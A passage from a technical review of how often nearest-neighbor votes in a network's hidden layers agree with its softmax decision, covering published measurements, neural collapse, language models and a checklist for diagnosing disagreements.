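| Cohen and colleagues | Two-layer perceptron, LeNet and Wide-ResNet 28-10, each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Input to the last linear layer | 30 | – | Dataset (implied) | – | Near 100% for the deeper networks, shown as curves |
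| Hanawa and colleagues | Seven networks on images, text and tables | Last hidden layer | 1 | Cosine | Dataset | 500, repeated ten times | 74% to 100% |
| Baldock and colleagues | ResNet18, VGG16 and a seven-layer perceptron, each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN | Softmax output | 30 | – | Dataset (implied) | – | More than 99.99% |
| Drory and colleagues | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 256 outputs of the penultimate layer | 10 to 300, chosen per input | – | Dataset | – | Median chi-square distance 0.143 |

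### From the first layer to the last

Yadav and Chaudhuri compared the softmax head's predicted class with the label of the single closest training image at each layer. On MNIST, agreement at the seven layers was 96.2%, 97.7%, 97.9%, 98.3%, 99.5%, 99.7% and 99.8%. On CIFAR-10, agreement was 32.8% after the first convolution, 75.6% after the network's three main blocks, 87.7% after the subsequent average pooling, and 88.1% at the final linear layer.

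That final layer is probably the head's linear layer, judging by its name, so its output would be the logits. Neighbors in that layer would then be training images with similar class scores. The 87.7% agreement rate after pooling is for the vector that the head receives.

These two rates differ by only 4 images in 1,000. Even if the logit vote matched the softmax decision on four images where the pooled-vector vote did not, and the reverse never happened, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. The CIFAR-10 results are good evidence for searching late in the network, but they don't show that the logits are a better place to search than the pooled vector. On MNIST, the last-layer vote diverged from the softmax decision on two images, and the Wilson interval for its agreement rate runs from 99.3% to 99.9%.

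The network contributes little to the high agreement at the first MNIST layer. Hanawa and colleagues also searched for neighbors using raw pixels, and the closest digit by cosine similarity matched a small network's prediction 94% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the same search matched only 29% or 30% of predictions, depending on the network. CIFAR-10 is therefore a much better dataset for testing whether a network's representations make the neighbors agree with its softmax decision.

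### The identical class test

Hanawa and colleagues compared ways of choosing the one training example that best explains a prediction. In their identical class test, an explanation passes if the most similar training example belongs to the class the model predicted. They treat this as a minimal requirement for plausibility, since a user shown a dog as the reason for the answer "cat" may dismiss a correct prediction. If the similarity measure ignores labels, the pass rate is the rate at which the nearest neighbor's dataset label (k = 1) agrees with the model's prediction.

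They ran the test ten times per model. Each time they trained the model on a random subset of the training data, drew 500 test inputs and searched the subset for the example most similar to each one. For CIFAR-10 the subset held 5,000 images, and they had already trained the models on the full training set. The table gives average pass rates for the seven models with hidden layers.

| Model and data | Head accuracy | Raw input, cosine | Last hidden layer, Euclidean | Last hidden layer, cosine | Last hidden layer, dot product | Loss gradient, cosine |
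|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 98% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 99% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 89% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 29% | 75% | 78% | 20% | 99% |
| LSTM, TREC (types of question) | 86% | 73% | 89% | 89% | 93% | 100% |
| LSTM, AG News (news topics) | 80% | 47% | 84% | 85% | 89% | 100% |
| Perceptron, Vehicle (types of vehicle) | 77% | 66% | 72% | 74% | 26% | 100% |
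| Perceptron, Segment (image regions) | 98% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 17% | 97% |

At the last hidden layer, the agreement rates for Euclidean distance and cosine similarity never differ by more than three points. The dot product is far less reliable because long vectors tend to produce larger dot products. For the blurry digit at (2.0, 1.6), a distant 9 at (1, 9) would have a dot product of 16.4, compared with only 6.7 for image A, the closest by Euclidean distance. Hanawa and colleagues found that measures of this kind often selected the same few training examples with very long vectors, whatever their class.

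MobileNetV2, a compact image network, misclassified about 11% of test images, yet its pass rate rounds to 100%, so divergences made up at most 0.5% of inputs. Even if every divergence fell on one of the network's errors, the nearest neighbor would still have matched the head's wrong class on about 95% of those errors. In most studies, the overall rate reveals much less about agreement on errors.

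The small convolutional network reached only 78% agreement on the same dataset, possibly because it fits its own training data poorly. With about 12,000 parameters and 72% test accuracy, it probably misclassifies many training images too. Those errors would limit the gold-label agreement rate, because even if the head gave every nearest neighbor the same class as the test input, the rate would only equal the head's accuracy on those neighbors. A predicted-label vote would remove that limit and show whether it explains the low rate.

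The results in the gradient column look best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure. A loss gradient records how the loss on an example would change with each of the model's weights. Computing it requires a label. They used the dataset label for each training example and the class predicted by the softmax head for the test input, so the search for neighbors already depends on the head's prediction.

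They derive what this does in a linear softmax model. Let r be the vector of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the example's label. The gradient similarity of two examples is then

cos(r, r′) × cos(h, h′)

where h and h′ are the vectors that the linear layer receives. The first factor is never negative when the labels match, and it can be negative when they differ.

If we apply the measure to the head in the blurry digit example, image A (a 9) has a similarity of −0.83 to the digit and image C (a 4) has 0.99, although A is closer. If we change the digit's label from 4 to 9, A's similarity rises to 1.00, even though the representations and weights are the same. The measure works much like a soft same-class filter, so its average pass rate of 99.6% is poor evidence that the training data near an input support the head's answer.

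The same caution applies to other searches that use the predicted class. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) multiply each activation by its connection weight to the predicted class before searching for neighbors. They write that this finds neighbors from that class and makes the retrieval module mimic the network better.

### Searching after the softmax

Baldock and colleagues measured how many layers a network needs before its answer is effectively settled. They took a vote of 30 neighbors at the input, after a series of layers and after the softmax. An input's prediction depth is the earliest point from which every vote matches the network's final class. If the vote after the softmax still differs, the input has no prediction depth. They found no such inputs in the large majority of their models, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 in the rest.

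High accuracy can't explain this agreement. The networks' accuracy ranged from 95% on SVHN down to 29% for the perceptron on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. An accuracy of 29% doesn't guarantee any agreement.

There is a geometric reason to expect the result, however. After the softmax, each example is a vector p of class probabilities. If the network has fitted its training data with near certainty, almost every training example lies close to a corner, a point with probability 1 for the example's own class and 0 for the rest. The squared distance from a test input's p to the corner for class c is

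‖p‖² + 1 − 2p_c

This distance is smallest for the class with the largest p_c, which is the class the head predicts, so the nearest training examples come from that class however inaccurate the head is on new inputs. Baldock and colleagues trained without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and networks trained that way usually fit their training data closely.

In the blurry digit's case, the training examples are not near the corners. The head gives the five neighboring images probabilities of only 0.44 to 0.58 for their own classes. The digit's own probabilities are closest to the corner for class 4, but a search after the softmax ranks the five neighbors in the same order as before, so the vote is still three to two for 9.

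A rate above 99.99% at this point therefore reflects how confidently the network fits its training set. It can't be used to estimate agreement at the last hidden layer, where a developer would normally look for examples to display.

### Training and overfitting

Cohen and colleagues found neighbors by comparing the vectors that enter the last linear layer. They plotted agreement on test data throughout training for three architectures: a perceptron with one hidden layer of 640 units, LeNet (an early convolutional network) and a 28-layer Wide-ResNet. Agreement rose during training and was higher for the deeper networks. They reported agreement of about 100% for deep networks but gave no exact rates, and the curves can't be read precisely enough to distinguish 98% from 99.5%.

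They concluded that a network's predictions rest on a neighbor search in the space it has learned. But they also fitted a support vector machine and logistic regression to the same vectors, and both of these linear classifiers matched the network with very high probability too. If matching outputs showed that the network runs a neighbor search, they would equally show that it runs a support vector machine. A simpler reading is that a well-trained network separates the classes so cleanly in its last hidden layer that most sensible classifiers give the same answer there.

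The neighbors and the linear classifiers behaved differently in the overfitting experiments. When the Wide-ResNet was trained on randomly assigned labels, the KL divergence between the neighbors' vote shares and the softmax probabilities was similar on training and test data until the network had memorized the training set. It then fell towards zero on training data and rose on test data. The support vector machine and logistic regression showed this split less consistently.

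They then forced overfitting with real labels by training on a subset of the data without augmentation or weight decay. The training and test values separated again once the network had memorized the subset. Test values rose slightly for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the separation began a little earlier, when training accuracy reached 90%.

Part of this drift could be growing confidence, which changes the KL divergence even when both top classes stay the same. For example, if the vote shares are 80% and 20% and the softmax moves from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.43. The overfitting results don't include the agreement rates needed to separate the effect of confidence from changes in how often the top classes match. Even so, they give another reason to measure agreement only on test data, since the training values looked best in the networks that had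 generalized worst.

Drory and colleagues reached a similar view of networks and neighbors by adding wrong labels to the training data. If 30% of CIFAR-10 images receive a label drawn at random from the ten classes, an image's neighbors should be labeled with its true class about 73% of the time and with each other class about 3% of the time. The typical softmax output was close to these shares. When the wrong labels were concentrated in one region, the network predicted them there. On MNIST, accuracy stayed near 100% when 20% of the labels were wrong and spread at random, but fell to about 80% when the wrong labels were concentrated.

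These patterns fit a neighbor vote, but they would also appear if the head had learned how often each label goes with each kind of image. They also summarize many images, so they can't show how often the two readouts agree on individual images.

Drory and colleagues provide more direct evidence, a median chi-square distance of 0.143 after picking the best k for each image. If the formula includes a factor of one half, that is the distance when softmax gives one class a probability of 1.00 and the neighbors give it 75% of their votes, with the rest going to one other class. The median can't be converted into an agreement rate, because a small distance doesn't guarantee that the top classes match.

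### Why one Wide-ResNet gives 88% and another nearly 100%

Two studies, one by Yadav and Chaudhuri and the other by Cohen and colleagues, tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for neighbors in nearly the same place, just before the last linear layer. Their agreement rates differ by roughly twelve percentage points. Sampling error can't explain this gap, because the 95% interval around 87.7% on 1,000 images is only about two points either way. The studies used different values of k and networks of different depth, and they may also have differed in distance measure and training.

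The difference in k is the most obvious explanation, since 30 neighbors can outvote one odd or mislabeled image. If each neighbor independently had an 88% chance of matching the softmax's class, a vote of 30 would choose that class almost every time. Real neighbors aren't independent, since an input near the boundary between cats and dogs is likely to have many neighbors from the wrong side. A larger k would probably raise the 88%, but finding out by how much would require running the vote.

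Agreement can be high even with a single neighbor. Hanawa and colleagues found nearly 100% agreement for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with k = 1 and cosine similarity. Their results also make the choice of distance measure an unlikely explanation for low agreement, unless Cohen and colleagues used an unusual one such as the dot product.

How well the network was trained may matter more. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report their network's accuracy, but their experiment on removing neighbors allows a rough estimate. Removing a test image's nearest neighbor and retraining changed the predicted label for 21.2% of CIFAR-10 test images. Two different labels can't both be right, so the error rates of the original and retrained networks add up to at least 21.2%. If the two are about equally accurate, each is right on at most about 89% of images, whereas well-trained 28-layer Wide-ResNets usually exceed 95%.

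Lower test accuracy can't be the whole explanation either, because MobileNetV2 was also about 89% accurate. The two networks may differ in how well they fitted the training images that were searched for neighbors. If the shallower Wide-ResNet misclassified a tenth of its training images, a gold-label vote with k = 1 would lose about that much agreement even if the head assigned every neighbor to the same class as the test image.

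This fits the numbers, but it is a conjecture because none of the five studies varies k, depth and training separately on the same data. A developer could settle most of the question by training both Wide-ResNets the same way, recording their training accuracy, and running gold-label and predicted-label votes with k = 1 and k = 30.

### Vision transformers and language models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no reported rate of agreement between neighbor votes and the softmax decision for vision transformers or fine-tuned language models, though one may exist. The largest label set in the measurements above is CIFAR-100's, with 100 classes. Researchers still compute neighbor votes, but mostly to judge the quality of a representation.

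*Representation by Design in Generation* (2026), which studies image-generating transformers, classifies each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by a weighted vote of 20 neighbors from 1,281,167 training images. The vote replaces a trained linear classifier, so there is no softmax decision to compare it with. Still, the search is large enough to show that measuring agreement on a thousand classes is practical.

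*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) scores neighbor-based predictions at each layer of fine-tuned models. The scores generally rise with depth, as in the older image studies, but they measure how well the neighbors predict the correct answer, not the model's own decision. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) works with a vision transformer but uses a separate ResNet-50 to find each image's ten neighbors. It compares the neighbors' labels with the image's assigned label, not with the transformer's decision, to find labels that look suspicious.

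The nearest recent equivalent uses linear probes, small linear classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the answer the model would choose. The probes for the model's own answer were often more than 90% accurate, and they were more accurate than the probes for the correct answer.

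If neighbors behave like these probes, a predicted-label vote would match such a model more often than a gold-label vote would. But 90% is not an estimate of the agreement rate for a neighbor vote, because the probes learned their weights from the model's answers and a neighbor vote has no weights to fit.

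## Why the head and the vote disagree

The softmax head and the neighbor search can disagree even when they start from the same vector, because they treat its directions differently. The head multiplies the vector by its weights, so some directions affect its decision strongly and others have no effect. The neighbor search uses Euclidean distance, which counts every direction equally. The other causes of disagreement mostly involve which training examples lie near the input and what labels they have.

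### Directions the head ignores

Suppose a network has two units in its last hidden layer, and its head uses only the first coordinate, choosing class A when it is positive and class B otherwise. The training set contains six points, and the input is h = (0.2, 3).

| Training point | Class | Euclidean distance from h | Distance along the first coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 3.10 | 0.8 |
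| (1.2, 0.2) | A | 2.97 | 1.0 |
| (0.8, −0.1) | A | 3.16 | 0.6 |
| (−1, 3) | B | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| (−1.1, 3.1) | B | 1.30 | 1.3 |
| (−0.9, 2.9) | B | 1.10 | 1.1 |

The head classifies every training point correctly and chooses A for the input, but the three nearest training points are all B. If we measure distance only along the first coordinate, the one the head uses, the three nearest are all A. So even a unanimous vote can contradict a head that has no training errors.

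Real layers leave much more room for such disagreement. Only the differences between the classes' weight vectors affect which class wins, and with C classes these differences span at most C − 1 directions. In the perceptron that Cohen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the head receives 640 numbers and chooses among ten classes, so its decision depends on at most nine directions. An input can move any distance along the other 631 without changing the decision, while its neighbors change completely. One remedy is to weight the distance by the head's weights.

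### When the head matches the nearest class mean

A simpler relative of the neighbor vote shows when the two readouts have to agree. Let μ_c be the average representation of the training examples in class c, and choose the class whose mean is closest to h. The squared distance expands to

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 μ_c · h + ‖μ_c‖²

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest mean belongs to the class with the largest value of

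μ_c · h − ‖μ_c‖² / 2

A trained linear head with weights μ_c and biases −‖μ_c‖²/2, where μ_c is the mean of class c, chooses the nearest class mean for every input. Multiplying all the weights and biases by the same positive number doesn't change the choice, and neither does adding the same vector to every class's weights or the same number to every bias.

In the example, μ_A is (1, 0.03) and μ_B is (−1, 3). The input scores −0.2 for A and 3.8 for B, so the nearest-mean rule picks B, as the neighbors do. The means differ mostly in the second coordinate, which the head ignores, and the line through them is 56 degrees from the direction the head uses. The head and the nearest-mean rule both classify all six training points correctly, so checking them on the training data would not reveal the difference.

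Reasoning from class means to individual neighbors requires compact classes. Suppose that every training point lies within a distance r of its class mean, and that the input is closer to μ_c than to any other mean by more than 2r. Then every training example of class c is closer to the input than any example of another class, and a gold-label vote goes to c for any k up to the size of that class. In the example, r is 0.26 and the input is 1.87 closer to μ_B than to μ_A, which is more than 2r = 0.52, so the vote has to be B and the disagreement comes entirely from the head's weights.

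### Neural collapse

Late training tends to produce both conditions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image networks that keep training after they classify essentially all their training data correctly. They describe four changes in the last hidden layer, which they call neural collapse:

- The training examples of each class gather around their class mean.
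- The class means become equally far from the overall mean μ_G, with equal angles between them.
- The head's weight vector for each class lines up with μ_c − μ_G.
- The head's decision approaches the nearest-class-mean rule.

They prove that the last two properties follow from the first two if the head is the best linear fit under squared error. Its weights are then α(μ_c − μ_G) for some positive α, and its score for class c is, apart from a constant,

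α (μ_c − μ_G) · (h − μ_G)

Unlike the nearest-mean rule, this score doesn't correct for the length of each class mean. When all the means are equally far from μ_G, the correction is the same for every class, so leaving it out doesn't change which class is chosen. If one mean were farther from μ_G than the rest, this head would choose that class more often than the nearest-mean rule does.

A second theorem covers cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It builds on an earlier result that, for almost every linearly separable dataset of fixed representations, gradient descent moves the head towards the boundary with the widest margin. For the six points above, that boundary slopes, and the input falls on the B side. The head in the example therefore either had not finished training or had also been shaped by other training points.

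The theorems assume that the representations have collapsed completely. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) argues that such idealized models hide the factors that keep practical networks from exact collapse. Measurements are needed to determine how close real networks come.

Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network on seven image datasets with balanced classes, and plotted how often the head and the nearest class mean disagreed on test images. The disagreement fell toward zero as training continued, but they report it only as curves. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, give numbers for ResNets. The table shows the percentage of test images on which the network's answer differed from the nearest class mean at each layer. The "Early" column was measured when training accuracy reached 99.5%, and all other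 columns at the end of training.

| Dataset | Test accuracy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | After pooling, early | After pooling, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 15.57 | 10.05 | 3.97 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.8% | 26.44 | 21.20 | 16.62 | 9.01 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| STL10 | 54.1% | 59.84 | 56.96 | 51.36 | 15.32 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.0% | 52.88 | 40.80 | 25.59 | 10.22 | 2.61 | 0.37 |
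| CIFAR-100 | 53.3% | 76.62 | 69.76 | 58.56 | 37.82 | 18.76 | 5.23 |

The head receives the pooled vector. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the head is wrong on almost half of the test images but differs from the nearest-mean prediction on only 0.4%. Two classifiers with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on about 32%. So the agreement on STL10 can't be a by-product of accuracy, though it could be on MNIST.

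The drop in mismatch between layer 4 and the pooled vector shows the effect of ignored directions in a real network. Layer 4 produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image, and pooling averages them. Pooling has no learned weights, yet it reduces the mismatch on CIFAR-10 from 10.22% to 0.37%. Distances on the full grid depend partly on where in the image each feature occurs. The head receives only the averages, so those differences in position can't affect its decision.

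Longer training helped most on CIFAR-100, where the mismatch fell from 18.76% to 5.23%, but on STL10 the mismatch rose slightly. These rates are for class means, which average over many examples. A single nearest neighbor can be much less reliable. Yadav and Chaudhuri's nearest neighbors differed from the head on 12.3% of CIFAR-10 images at the same position in a different network.

On training data, Ben-Shaul and Dekel again plot the mismatch without listing values. They point out that late in training the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, so its mismatch with the nearest-mean rule is almost the same as that rule's error rate. A low mismatch on training data is therefore little evidence about inputs the network gets wrong.

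The collapse is also weaker on new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that it occurs reliably on training data in many settings but not on test data. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes a "weak" form of test collapse, in which test inputs gather around any class mean, and a "strong" form, in which they gather around the correct one. The weak form would be enough for agreement, since the head and the neighbors can both pick the same wrong class. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the review reports that both forms were less complete than the collapse on training data. This is compatible with the low mismatch in the table, because an input can be some distance from every class mean and still be clearly closer to one than to the others.

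### Language models

A language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) is also a classifier, with one class per token. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) explain why neural collapse should be harder to reach in language models. The classes far outnumber the dimensions of the representation, some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually stops after a few passes over the data. The same context can also have different correct next tokens. Over half of the sequences in their training data, which consists of synthetic children's stories, begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of those.

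Wu and Papyan trained small models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on 29,233 token classes. On validation text, the head and the nearest class mean agreed far more often than chance, and agreement generally rose with model size and training. With so many classes, though, the two could agree far more often than chance and still often disagree, and the paper shows the rates only in plots. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, higher agreement correlated with better predictions (R² = 0.49).

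The heads' weights did not line up with the class means as the models grew. The heads also had no biases, so the boundary between any two classes passes through the origin. A head like this can match the nearest-mean rule everywhere only if all the class means are equally far from the origin. That looks unlikely here, because the mean for the token "well" was about half as far from the overall center as the average token's mean.

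Newer work on larger models suggests that the classes stay spread out. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, analyzed 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance in the representations was among contexts followed by the same token. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, the share was 69% and the class means were unusual. Within each family, the share did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

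Abrahao argues that this spread stores information about the context, and that we shouldn't expect more training to remove it. A proof for the two-token case supports this by showing that if the choice between two tokens depends on context, the representations must remain spread along the directions the head uses. Abrahao does not measure how often the head agrees with the nearest mean. They can still agree often when the spread is large, provided the tokens remain separated, but agreement is no longer guaranteed as it would be with compact classes.

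Abrahao also shows that a common piece of evidence for collapse, the average cosine between class means, is uninformative. Once the means are centered on their own average and have equal lengths, this value is exactly −1/(C − 1), whether or not the network has learned anything. A developer who wants to know whether the head follows the nearest-mean rule can test this directly by counting how often their predictions match. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) defines such a count for any dataset and layer, and calls it the matching rate.

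### Local density and class imbalance

A vote favors the class with more training examples near the input, even if the input is on another class's side of the head's boundary. Suppose class A has training points at 0, −1 and −2 along a line, class B has points at 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the head's boundary is at 0.5. An input at 0.4 is on the A side, and its nearest neighbor is the A point at 0. But the next two nearest points are B, so a vote with k = 3 goes to B.

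Class imbalance has the same effect throughout the dataset, because a common class usually has more examples near any boundary. It also affects the head. According to research that Wu and Papyan review, imbalance distorts the symmetric arrangement of class means in neural collapse, and severe imbalance distorts it further.

To look for this cause, the developer can tabulate the disagreements by the head's class and the vote's class. If the head predicts a rare class and the vote a common one much more often than the reverse, class imbalance is the likely explanation. Rerunning the vote with equal numbers of stored examples per class should remove many of these cases. Differences in density between classes of equal size are harder to spot, but there the nearest neighbor will often have the head's class while the rest outvote it.

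### Vector length under cosine distance

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but the head's decision can depend on it. For the blurry digit at (2.0, 1.6), the head gives class 4 a logit of 2.0 and class 9 a logit of 1.8. An input at (0.8, 0.64) points in the same direction but is 40% as long. Its logits are 0.8 for class 4 and 0.84 for class 9, so the head chooses 9. The bias of 0.2 for class 9 matters more when the vector is short.

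When a head has biases, it can assign different classes to two inputs whose hidden vectors point in the same direction but differ in length. Cosine similarity retrieves the same neighbors for both inputs, so the vote must then disagree with the head on at least one of them, whatever the training data look like. These disagreements cluster among inputs with unusually short vectors, where the biases have the most influence, and many of them should disappear under Euclidean distance. If the head has no biases, vector length has no effect on its decision, so Euclidean distance takes an irrelevant property into account.

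### Small k near a boundary

Near a boundary between classes, the neighbors have mixed labels, and a small sample of them can easily have the wrong majority. Drory and colleagues derive a formula for how often the most common label among k neighbors is correct, treating the labels as independent draws. The same formula gives the chance that the vote matches the head. With two classes, if each neighbor has a 60% chance of carrying the head's class, the vote matches the head 60% of the time with k = 1, 68% with k = 5 and about 96% with k = 75.

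Real neighbors are not independent, so the improvement with k will usually be smaller. A larger k also makes agreement less likely if the head's class is in the minority around the input. When a small sample causes the disagreement, the vote tends to be close, the head tends to give its top two classes similar probabilities, and the winner of the vote often changes between nearby values of k. None of this applies to the six-point example, where the vote is unanimous for B at k = 3 and remains B at k = 5.

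### Mislabeled neighbors

A few wrong labels can change a vote without changing the decision of the head, which has learned from the whole training set. With 30% random labels, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Drory and colleagues, the vote for an input well inside its own class is wrong about 27% of the time with k = 1. With k = 5, the vote is tied or wrong about 5% of the time, according to their formula.

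When wrong labels are concentrated in one region, the network tends to learn them, so the softmax head and the neighbor vote agree on the wrong class. Mislabeled neighbors therefore cause the most disagreement when the errors are scattered and k is small.

Developers can use disagreements between the vote and the head to look for labeling errors. The clearest sign of such errors is a vote that contradicts the head when the neighbors' gold labels are counted but matches it when their predicted labels are counted. It helps to check whether the same training examples keep appearing as neighbors, because some examples are among the nearest neighbors of very many inputs. Drory and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong labels harmed neighbor votes much more when they were concentrated on such examples than when they were spread evenly.

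### Approximate search

If the neighbor search is approximate, rerunning it as an exact search on every input where the head and the vote disagree shows which disagreements come from missed neighbors. The developer should also rerun it on a sample of the inputs where they agree, because a missed neighbor can cause an agreement that would disappear under an exact search.

### Layers that have not yet separated the classes

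The classes still overlap at an early layer, so the mismatch in Ben-Shaul and Dekel's table is high at layer 1 and falls with depth. They found a similar decline through the layers of BERT, a language model they fine-tuned for two-class text tasks, but they give no figures for it.

The depth at which the classes separate depends on what the network had to learn. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on random labels, a neighbor vote could reproduce the training labels only in the last layers. With real labels, its accuracy improved gradually with depth. If a network has memorized some of its training data, the neighbor vote may disagree with the head even in a fairly late layer.

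Some disagreements between the vote and the head disappear when the developer runs the neighbor search on the vector the head receives, which is the output of the last hidden layer. These disagreements are common at layers where the vote is inaccurate. If the vote for an input still contradicts the head at the last hidden layer, the disagreement needs another explanation.

### Do networks and neighbor classifiers differ in kind?

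All of these causes fit the view that a well-trained network is close to a neighbor classifier, with exceptions that a developer can diagnose. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, argue that the two differ more fundamentally. A neighbor classifier depends only on its training data and settings, whereas a network also depends on its random starting weights. They tested how much the starting weights matter by training four networks on CIFAR-10, two of them identical except for those weights, and then training all four again on random labels.

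To compare two networks, Gu and Tresp used an image generator to find images that one network assigned most strongly to a given class. They then measured the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs on those images. Networks trained on true labels were extremely similar despite different initializations, sizes and architectures. Networks trained on random labels differed greatly, even when only the initialization had changed. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, so the differences concern inputs outside it. Gu and Tresp conclude that networks have one way to learn and many ways to memorize, and that this makes them qualitatively different from nearest-neighbor classifiers.

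The experiment is good evidence that memorizing networks vary from run to run, but Gu and Tresp did not run a neighbor classifier. Their argument fits one that searches a fixed space, such as raw pixels. A network's hidden representations change with the random start, and the neighbor vote changes with them, so two networks could give very different answers while each still matched its own neighbors. Cohen and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they compared each network with its own neighbors in their overfitting runs and found that the resemblance weakened on test data after memorization. With true labels, Gu and Tresp's networks were nearly as consistent as a neighbor classifier would be, so their result gives little reason to expect disagreement in a network that has learned its task well.

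## Interpreting a case where they disagree

A disagreement can come from the neighbor search, the training labels, the input or the softmax head. The search settings are the easiest to rule out, so the developer should check them first and draw conclusions about the input last. The checks below don't require the input's correct label, which is usually unknown in deployment.

| Step | Check | Result | What it supports |
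|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the vote with other values of k, another distance and an exact search | The winning class changes | Unstable vote |
| 2 | Measure the gap between the top two classes, in the head and in the vote | Both gaps are small | Boundary case |
| 3 | Read the neighbors and compare their dataset labels with the head's predictions for them | Some dataset labels are wrong | Label error |
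| 4 | Compare the distance to the neighbors with typical distances | The neighbors are unusually far away | Unfamiliar input |
| 5 | Run the vote at earlier layers and consider where the input came from | Earlier layers favor another class, and someone could have altered the input | Manipulated input |
| 6 | Review what remains | No earlier step explains the divergence | Possible head error |

### Stability and margins

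The developer should choose the list of alternative settings in advance and record how many of them contradict the head. Trying new settings until one agrees would hide the divergence without explaining it. For the blurry digit, the Euclidean vote goes to 9 at every k from 1 to 5, and the cosine vote is tied at k = 4. The vote is fairly stable, so the second check is worth doing. If the winner had changed between settings, the divergence would be a result of the settings and not evidence against the head.

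The vote's margin for the digit is one vote out of five. The head's margin is 0.2 in logits, or 0.09 in probability. Dividing the logit gap by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors turns it into a distance:

(z_4 − z_9) / ‖w_4 − w_9‖ = 0.2 / √2 = 0.14

The digit is therefore 0.14 from the head's boundary, and its nearest training image is 0.22 away. Both distances are small, so this is a boundary case, and neither 4 nor 9 has strong support.

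When the margins differ in size, the answer with the narrower margin is weaker. A unanimous neighbor vote against the softmax head is a reason to doubt the head if its margin is narrow, while a three-to-two vote against a wide head margin probably reflects one or two stray neighbors. If both margins are wide, the developer should check the labels next. Many networks give nearly every input a high top probability, so the developer needs a reference for "wide" and "narrow", such as the margins on a few thousand held-out inputs.

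### Labels of the neighbors

Bilgin and Gunestas, in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, take an input that the model misclassified and run its neighbors through the same model. If the model also misclassifies a neighbor from the input's true class, it may fit that region poorly. If most neighbors belong to another class and the model classifies them correctly, the input is probably an outlier or close to a boundary.

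These rules apply only when the input's true class is known. Without it, the developer can still compare the gold-label and predicted-label votes. If only the gold-label vote disagrees with the head, either the neighbors' labels are wrong or the head is wrong about the whole region. Both explanations fit the same votes, so someone has to look at the examples to tell which is right.

Rajani and colleagues tested how well such disagreements identify label errors. They took 1,666 training pairs from SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset, and mislabeled 10% of them. For each development input, they compared the prediction of a fine-tuned BERT language model with the label of the single nearest training neighbor. When the two differed, they flagged the neighbor as possibly mislabeled. Over three runs, precision averaged 0.84 and recall 0.73.

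With about 167 wrong labels, these figures correspond to roughly 145 suspected errors, of which about 122 were real. Ranking the training pairs by loss, a common way to find label errors, required checking about 65% of the set, or nearly 1,100 pairs, to do as well.

The experiment supports using a divergence to find mistakes in the training set, but the search can find a wrong label only if the example is the nearest neighbor of some development input. The experiment had 9,842 development inputs for 1,666 training pairs, and a developer with fewer held-out inputs would probably find fewer errors. Rajani and colleagues also introduced the errors deliberately, whereas human annotators tend to make mistakes on ambiguous examples, where the head is also less reliable. The method did find several real errors in a larger version of the dataset with its original labels, but Rajani and colleagues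 note that not all of the suspected examples were mislabeled.

The high precision also suggests that the nearest neighbor is a poor detector of the head's own mistakes, probably because it usually belongs to the class the head wrongly predicted. BERT was right on only 75.7% of test inputs when trained on this split without added errors, so it probably made more than 2,000 mistakes on the development inputs. If the neighbors' classes had often differed from those wrong predictions, far more than about 23 correctly labeled pairs would have become suspects.

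Test labels can be wrong as well. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images that their multi-layer vote assigned, with high credibility, to a class other than the dataset label. They found images with wrong or ambiguous labels, including a 4 labeled as a 9, in MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), but none in GTSRB (traffic signs). The developer should therefore check the test label before counting a disagreement as an error by the head or the vote.

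### Distance to the neighbors

Every input has nearest neighbors, even if they barely resemble it. To check whether the neighbors are close enough to be relevant, the developer can compare their distance from the input with the same distance for held-out inputs that the head classifies correctly. Training inputs are a bad reference because the network has already fitted them.

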